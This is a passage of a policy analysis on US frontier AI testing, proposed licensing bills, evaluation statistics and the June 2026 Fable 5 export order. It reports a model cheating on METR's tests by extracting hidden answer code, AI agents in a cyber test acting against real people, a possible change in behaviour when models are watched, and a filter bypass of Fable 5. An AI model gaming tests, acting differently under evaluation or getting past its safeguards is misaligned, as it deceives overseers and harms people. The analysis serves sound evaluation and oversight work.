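Each arrangement covers a different set of companies. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISSI but is not among the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with testing agreements in May. A developer such as Anthropic may now deal with CAISSI's testers under its agreement, the NSA under Executive Order 14409, and an auditor under the accord. It could withdraw from all three arrangements without breaking a federal law.

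### Who should do the testing

There is a strong case for the NSA to do the testing because its staff have security clearances, know what foreign attackers can do, and can run secret tests on secure systems. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants compulsory reviews, argues that outside testing organizations lack both the capacity and the clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

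Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that no outside experts can catch mistakes. The NSA's expertise in hacking is also of little use in testing models for biological or chemical capability.

CAISI covers more subjects and already works with the developers. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the centre. The questions are ambiguous because the same process could make a useful substance or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. FedScoop reports that the models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

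A civilian centre can publish work like this, and outside researchers can then criticize it. But CAISSI is a fragile basis for a licensing system, because it has no power to demand a model and has changed its name twice and its leadership repeatedly in less than two years.

Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors, with cleared federal agencies keeping the final decision. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for government departments under long-term agreements that restrict their outside work. The government approves cloud-computing services for its own use in a similar way, with independent assessors checking a service and officials authorizing it.

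This answers part of Gottheimer's objection, because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. They also take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they are less independent of the NSA, because Liu would have the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, choose them. A centre that depends on the department for funding may hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. Having CAISSI choose or supervise the assessors would reduce this problem.

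Adding another assessor also takes time. Liu considers this manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, but a 30-day limit leaves little time for two organizations to test a model one after the other, so they would have to share access from the first day.

State governments cannot fill the gap. New York launched its own testing programme at Binghamton University in November 2026, with more than 80 scientists. The programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The state's RAISE Act will require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to give the scientists unreleased models.

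Splitting the tests among several organisations seems better than relying on a single tester. The NSA is best placed to run the secret part of a cyber test, and CAISI is best placed to run chemistry and biology tests and publish the methods. Research centres could check the work of both. For export control, one official would still have to combine the results into a single finding, because a developer cannot plan if the testers disagree.

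### Bills that would make testing compulsory

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has made the most direct proposal for compulsory access. His Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that this access includes the weights and the software needed to run them, so the NSA could test the model on its own machines. The bill covers a model that performs well on seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could modify to do so. Coverage therefore depends on what the model can do, not on what its safeguards allow. A board at NIST would choose the tests.

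The developer would not need approval to release a model or have to wait for the NSA to finish testing it. The NSA's director would only share guidance to inform voluntary action, and the developer could ignore the NSA's findings.

A developer that refuses access gets a notice and seven days to comply, then faces a penalty of at least $100,000 a day. Over a year, the minimum comes to $36.5 million, about 0.4% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. A large developer in a close race might pay that to keep its weights in-house, unless a court imposed much more.

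Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler of New York, goes further. The NSA would examine a model's potential for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons before its first release and again after substantial modifications. Each examination could take 30 days, or 60 with an extension. According to MeriTalk, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway.

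If a developer handed over a model on 1 March and the NSA found a serious danger, the developer could still release it that day under Executive Order 14409, because the order's waiting period is voluntary. Warner's bill would allow release from 22 March, whatever the NSA advised. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA until 31 March, or 30 April with an extension, and the developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

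Gottheimer's bill therefore comes close to a licensing system, with a deadline that protects developers from delay. Warner's bill does not, but it could have a similar effect when combined with existing export law. If the NSA told the Commerce Department what it had found, BIS could send the developer an is-informed letter before the 21 days were over. The government could then use evidence from the required access to stop foreign access to the model, if its disputed view of network access is correct.

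Under the FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, an under secretary of commerce would license independent private organizations to examine AI developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Otherwise, the developer would decide whether to release a model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the bill for letting companies make that decision about seriously dangerous models by weighing the costs and benefits themselves. It also expects the market for private examiners to take years to develop.

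*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) does not count dangerous information from a model as a risk if it is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could point to a textbook as such a source, but not to a rival's open-weight model. The AI Diffusion Rule, an export control, instead took the best open model as its baseline.

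Other proposals differ widely in how much they would require of developers. A 2025 bill would have the Department of Energy run standardized tests, some classified, on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, advanced models would need approval from a new federal department before deployment. The bill would also permanently ban "superintelligence", with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

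Anthropic has drafted its own bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would test their own models, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly. The government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule because it was subject to the June export order, but the rule would also give developers a hearing before a model was halted, which the June order did not.

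| Proposal | Who examines the model | Can the government stop a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act | NSA | No | Introduced in the Senate in July |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Generally yes, if it meets its deadlines | Before two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organizations | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk | Before a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
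| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | Yes | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer and registered evaluators | Only through a judge | Not introduced |

Senators from both parties also tried to write a joint bill. It would legally require developers to take reasonable steps against harm and let the commerce secretary ask them for proof, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

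On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which a single objection blocks. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In the House, Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He has not agreed to Trahan's changes, so she may now proceed without him.

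All bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. Lau and colleagues put these majorities at no fewer than 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

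A bill on compulsory testing needs only a majority to pass the House, but the Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate, and Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every Democrat voted for the bill, supporters would still need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lawler's sponsorship of the American AI Security Act shows that some Republicans favour compulsory review, though probably far fewer than an override would require.

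## Testing an unreleased model and reading the result

An agency with access to a model still has to test it and produce a finding that a licensing official can use. The closest public example is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two institutes published only a week after the model's launch. An American agency testing an American model might have more time, and perhaps a say in the release, but it would go through much the same steps.

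### Preparing the model

The tester has to choose which version of the model to test. Developers often serve a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely. It is cheaper to run but may perform slightly worse. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI ran the compressed copy on its own servers because Z.ai appears to serve that copy to its customers. CAISI then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching scores, which made a faulty set-up unlikely.

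The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3, citing the model's hosting arrangements. An official deciding on a licence would also want a record of exactly which file the agency tested, because otherwise a developer could submit one version and release another. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, could serve as that record.

Testers must next decide whether to leave the safeguards on. In its work on GLM-5.2, CAISI switched off the filters around the closed American models but left their refusal training in place, so those models' scores may understate what someone who stole the weights could do. How often a model refuses also depends on the wording of the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that simply asked it to build an attack on flawed software.

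A language model only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a harness, a program that carries out the commands the model writes and sends back the results. The tester also has to set a token budget, because a model that fails early might succeed if it kept going. On the simulated network, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, puts the cost of such a run at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

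### What Kimi K3 had to do

The 41 browser flaws in the assessment come from ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. For each flaw, the model gets the patch that fixes it and a vulnerable copy of V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model then has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for steps such as crashing the program or reading memory that should be inaccessible. The highest achievement is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

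Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average for the leading American models as 76.2%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, so its score reflects partial progress rather than the share of attacks that worked. A licensing rule based on the overall score would therefore restrict models for partial progress, and officials might prefer to count completed attacks.

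The simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four sections, and the attacker starts inside it. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The most important result, which the averages don't show, is that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once. The institutes concluded that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

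They called the results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone, which gives it a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings. The test network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders included a path for the attacker to find. Real companies would often be harder targets. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found in March 2026 that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But AISI thinks its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly understated what those models could do, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

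Scores can also change between reports. CAISI reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench two weeks before the joint assessment reported 24%, and neither report explains the change. The difference hardly matters when the leading models score 76%, but if the legal threshold were 23%, it would determine which side the model fell on.

### What ten attempts can show

A model that succeeds once in ten attempts may have a true success rate well above or below 10%. The table gives the range of true rates compatible with each result, using exact 95% confidence intervals. The calculation assumes the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success.

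| Result | True success rates that fit it |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 10 (Kimi K3 on the network) | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 in 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 in 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 7 in 10 (the best closed model) | 35% to 93% |
| 0 in 41 (Kimi K3, arbitrary code execution) | 0% to 9% |

Suppose a rule requires a licence for any model that completes the network attack at least half the time. In a test of ten attempts, nine or ten successes would put a model clearly above that line, and one or none would put it clearly below. A model that succeeds two to eight times could be on either side. Kimi K3 is therefore below the line, but the closed model that succeeded seven times is not clearly above it. Telling a true rate of 60% from a line at 50% takes at least 100 attempts.

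Ten attempts are more useful for comparing two models. If Kimi K3 and the best closed model had the same true success rate, a split as uneven as one success against seven would occur about 2% of the time, and one as uneven as one against six about 6% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that Kimi K3 was weaker, and the ExploitBench results strengthen it.

It is hardest to show that a model lacks an ability. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 20% success rate will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that it lacks the ability. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the tester needs 59 consecutive failures, the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05.

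Because attackers can try again, a 5% success rate would give them a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. At $85 a run, those attempts would cost $1,700. On a real network, early failures might alert the defenders, which would reduce the chance of success.

Repeating the same task also does not show how a model would do on other tasks. Sixty failures on The Last Ones would be good evidence about that task, but a differently built network might be easier for the model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends explicit statistical models that estimate how hard each task is and where the variation in scores comes from. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the paper, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can confuse different meanings of performance and misstate the uncertainty.

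### Using a 30-day window

Executive Order 14409 allows for at most thirty days, which is enough time to run existing tests many times. Sixty runs on the simulated network would cost about $5,100 at the price for Opus, and testers can run several copies of the network at once. Building a new test or running a trial with human volunteers in that time would be much harder.

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it nine days later. The assessment covered general ability, cyberattacks, safeguards and resistance to hijacking. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 took a week but included only a few cyber tests. A full assessment can therefore fit into 30 days, but that leaves about a week to check a surprising result or test a corrected version.

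An accident during testing could use up the whole window. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI reported this in August, paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and could resume most of its work only around the end of September. It now monitors tests as they run and restricts the agents' internet access more tightly. It had given them that access because a real attacker would have it, so the restrictions may make some tests less realistic.

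The agency could save time by testing in stages. It might run ten attempts on each task, stop where the result is clear, and spend the rest of the month on doubtful cases. It would have to set the stopping rules before it began, because a tester who keeps adding attempts until the result looks clear will reach a false conclusion more than 5% of the time.

### How the set-up moves the score

The same model can get very different scores depending on how the tester runs it and counts the results. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

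The model often cheated, by METR's definition, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task ruled out. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three estimates from the same set of runs:

- 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours;
- 71 hours when it discarded the runs with cheating, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours;
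- more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement rather than a measurement.

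None of METR's scoring rules quite suits a control on hacking. Getting hidden code out of a test system takes some of the skill the control targets, so counting it as a failure discards evidence of that skill. Counting it as a success would credit the model with a long programming task it did not do. An export test would do better to record such incidents separately.

The harness can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The test with the second harness also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

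ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the other harness to measure how well a model performs with its developer's own features. Confusing the two leads to bad comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness.

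An export test should normally use the strongest harness that a capable user could get or build, because foreign attackers would use the best one they could. If the control depends on whether a model is better than a freely available one, the tester should give each model the harness that suits it best, because otherwise a difference in results may come from the harness rather than the model.

### Comparing a model with people and earlier models

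A success rate alone means little to an official with no cybersecurity experience, so AISI sorts its shorter cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. Of the 70 tasks it used to compare open and closed models, 18 suited people with a technical background but little security training, and eight required at least ten years of experience. An official can understand what it means for a model to do an expert's work, but eight tasks are a small sample of that work.

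The other common yardstick is the date at which American models reached the same level. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months. It used a method that examiners developed for school tests, in which each student has an ability and each question a difficulty. For a model with ability θ and a task with difficulty δ, the chance of success is

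p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties by fitting them to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, with equal weight given to five fields, including cybersecurity. On its ability scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solved half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

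To convert points into months, CAISI plotted each country's best models by release date, drew a trend line for each country, and compared the dates at which the two lines reached the same score. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The statistical margin on DeepSeek's score was 28 points. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, American models had gained some 460 points in eight months, so 28 points equals about two weeks of progress at that rate.

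The choice of tests mattered much more. In DeepSeek's own results, its model matched American models that were only two months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited its model, or public test problems may have been in the model's training data. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate.

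The lag also depends on the ability tested and the measure used. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old American model overall but a four-month-old one on cyber tasks. AISI also found a four-month gap on its shorter cyber tasks, but a gap of nearly seven months on its simulated networks, where it had less evidence. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported in October that a DeepSeek model had scored 81.1 on a general benchmark, against 83.4 for an Anthropic model. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited estimates of a six-to-nine-month lag.

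These estimates help officials judge how soon others will catch up. They are less useful for deciding on a particular export, because a model can be months behind overall and still be able to carry out the attack that worries the government.

### Ability added after the test

A test result applies to a model and the software around it on the day of the test, and users can change both. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without new training. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of a long game. OpenAI raised the score by keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history instead. It already used both settings in its products, so a tester could have found this gain in advance, but testers cannot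 find gains that depend on tools nobody has built yet.

Further training can add more capability. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which SemiAnalysis says has exactly the same base model as GLM-5.2. An independent index of general ability put GLM-5.3 level with Kimi K3, which had beaten GLM-5.2 on the institutes' cyber tests a month earlier. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough chips can attempt the same kind of improvement.

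Testers can allow for this by writing a finding that covers a range of later changes. METR, for example, found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain risks, such as automated AI research. It later evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged it to be an improvement of that kind, with no critical changes in its design, training incentives or means of acting. A licence for a closed model could similarly cover small updates but require another test after substantial further training or the addition of powerful tools.

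No such condition can bind people who download open weights, so the tester would have to leave a safety margin by refusing to clear any model that comes close to the dangerous level. It could estimate how large the margin should be by training a copy of the model on hacking tasks for a few days and testing it again, though a determined group with more time might improve the model's hacking further.

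Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

### The two errors

An agency can hold back a harmless model or pass a dangerous one, and a pass mark that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. Suppose that a model is acceptable if its true success rate on the network attack is 30% and dangerous if it is 70%. The agency makes ten attempts and refuses a licence if the number of successes reaches the pass mark:

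| Successes that lead to refusal | Acceptable models held back | Dangerous models passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 62% | 0.2% |
| 5 or more | 15% | 5% |
| 7 or more | 1% | 35% |

Most new models are probably not dangerous. If five in every 100 are, an agency using the mark of five would correctly stop about five models and wrongly stop about 14, so roughly three-quarters of its refusals would be mistakes. With 60 attempts and a mark of 30, both error rates fall well below 1%. More testing is therefore the cheapest way to resolve a doubtful result, and an initial failure should lead to further attempts before the agency refuses a licence.

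Extra attempts reduce only random error. They will not correct a result that is wrong because the harness is too weak or the simulated network is much easier than a real one.

The harm from each of the two errors also depends on how the developer plans to release the model. With open weights, the agency can correct only a wrongful refusal, so it should set a low threshold for refusing release and retest refused models quickly. With a closed model, it can accept a somewhat greater chance of passing a dangerous one. The developer of a closed model also loses customers from the first day of delay.

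### Findings that can support a licence decision

A completed attack is the best evidence for requiring a licence. A single success, such as Kimi K3's, proves that a model can do the task under the test conditions, even if the tester cannot say how often. Before relying on such a result, officials should check the record of the run for signs that the model exploited a mistake in the simulation, and consider whether the target resembled a system worth protecting.

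A test can support permission to export a closed model by comparing it with one that anybody can download. If the closed model does clearly worse on the same tasks, with a suitable harness for each model, withholding it would achieve little. Showing a clear difference takes fewer attempts than measuring either model's success rate precisely.

Failing to find an ability is much weaker evidence than finding one. It can support the release of open weights only if the tester removed the safeguards, used a strong harness, made dozens of attempts against varied targets and left a margin for later improvements. An agency could approve network access to a closed model on weaker evidence than that.

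The agency should run more attempts before basing a decision on a result close to the threshold. It should not base a decision on an overall rating either, because poor results on other tasks can lower the rating enough to hide a specialized skill.

Whatever the result, the written finding has to include the test conditions. CAISI observes that many evaluations of AI systems do not specify precisely what they measured, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. A usable finding on Kimi K3 might be that the version hosted in July 2026, limited to 100 million tokens per attempt, completed an undefended 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, that its true success rate was probably below 45%, and that the testers did not try to improve the model by further training. Kimi K3 would then need a licence under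 a rule that covers any model able to complete the attack, but not under a rule that sets the threshold at a 50% success rate.

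## From assessment to licence: the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 orders of June 2026

The United States has only once put export controls on an AI model that the public was already using. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department wrote to the company and required a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The department published no test results to support the order. Most public information about the episode comes from Anthropic or from unnamed sources. The company and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was.

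### What the government had tested before the launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Like the later 5.1 versions, they shared one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had the strictest filters Anthropic had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for giving models with strong hacking skills to people who defend computer systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that Fable 5 without its safeguards would be "exceptionally strong" at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the safety of the public version depended on its filters.

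Testers spent the weeks before the launch trying to get past those filters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports thousands of hours of attempts by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and the company's own staff. Nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic warned at the launch that people would probably find one eventually, and that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower bypasses.

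It is less clear whether the government approved the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a weaker account, also from a source close to the company, in which Anthropic told the government the launch date several times and the government did not object. No law required approval. Executive Order 14409 was a week old, and the agencies had until August to set up its voluntary process. Even if an official did approve the launch, it is hard to know what that committed the government to.

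Officials were already unhappy with Anthropic over who had access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarizes a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources. Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organizations it planned to add to Project Glasswing, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. Anthropic withdrew that company's access, but according to the Post, officials were close to imposing export controls before anyone reported a problem with Fable 5. Gizmodo notes that Jeff Bezos owns the Post and is executive chairman of Amazon, the company whose report set off the order.

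### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers found a way of wording requests that led Fable 5 to identify flaws in software despite its filters. In one case the model also wrote code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Axios and Anthropic give these times for what followed, all in US Eastern time:

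- Thursday 11 June, evening: Amazon calls administration officials and shares its report. At least five other companies also call officials that evening or the next morning.
- Friday 12 June, early: officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, without success.
- 1 p.m.: according to an Anthropic source, the government gives the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provides no further details.
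- 5:21 p.m.: the Commerce Department's letter arrives.
- About 10 p.m.: users lose access to Fable 5.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access to both models too. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) describes automated work stopping halfway and companies moving to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

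David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defended the order. He said that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Lawfare). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to do either.

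Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later gave the same tasks to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could reproduce the attack demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

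Anthropic's comparison addresses the right question: whether the bypass gave anyone an ability they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic has a stake in the result, and the comparison covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. A bypass that produces harmless results on those tasks might produce dangerous ones on others. Anthropic says this bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and the government has published nothing that would let an outsider check.

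### Three letters from the commerce secretary

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter of 12 June, which required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. The requirement also covered the company's own foreign employees. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's usual online portal and that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

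News reports seem to disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, he gave no basis for them. Reuters reported that he cited a risk of the models reaching military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reports can be true if he named the danger but offered no evidence for it. Anthropic similarly complained that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

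This left Anthropic with little idea of what it had to fix. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask which criteria would lead him to lift the requirement, who would decide, and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the people who prepared them.

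Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Capacity reports that the list includes about 100 American government agencies and companies. Fable 5 remained under control, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. That makes sense if the government cared more about who used the model than about its filters, since it knew who would use Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

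In a third letter, on 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models. Miller reported his public statement that BIS had evaluated the risk of diversion "now presented" by the models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes another of his statements, that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Such an approval looks much like a licence, but the department removed the licence requirement instead of granting a licence, so it did not have to publish the conditions that Anthropic had met.

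Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but that it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials could test both the models and their safeguards, with staff help and computing power from Anthropic. Executive Order 14409 had only invited such cooperation. The promise is still voluntary, but Anthropic made it after the government had shown that it could shut down the company's best products.

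### Whose assessment it was

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, answered questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing on 14 July. His prepared statement, in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), does not mention Anthropic, but S&P Global (2026) reported his answers. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

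Jayapal pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis. He replied that another part of the Commerce Department handles assessment, and cited CAISI. In the reported exchange, he did not say that CAISI had assessed these two models before the letter, or what it had found.

The timing is a problem whichever way he meant it. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter. If CAISI did the evaluation in that time, it could have repeated Amazon's technique and perhaps tried it on a few other models, but little more. If the evaluation was older, the government had its evidence before the launch and did not object. CAISI also reportedly praised the old safeguards, which makes it even harder to see what it found wrong. Officials may have been thinking mainly of what the model could do without its safeguards and who might obtain it, which would fit the letter's emphasis on military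 intelligence.

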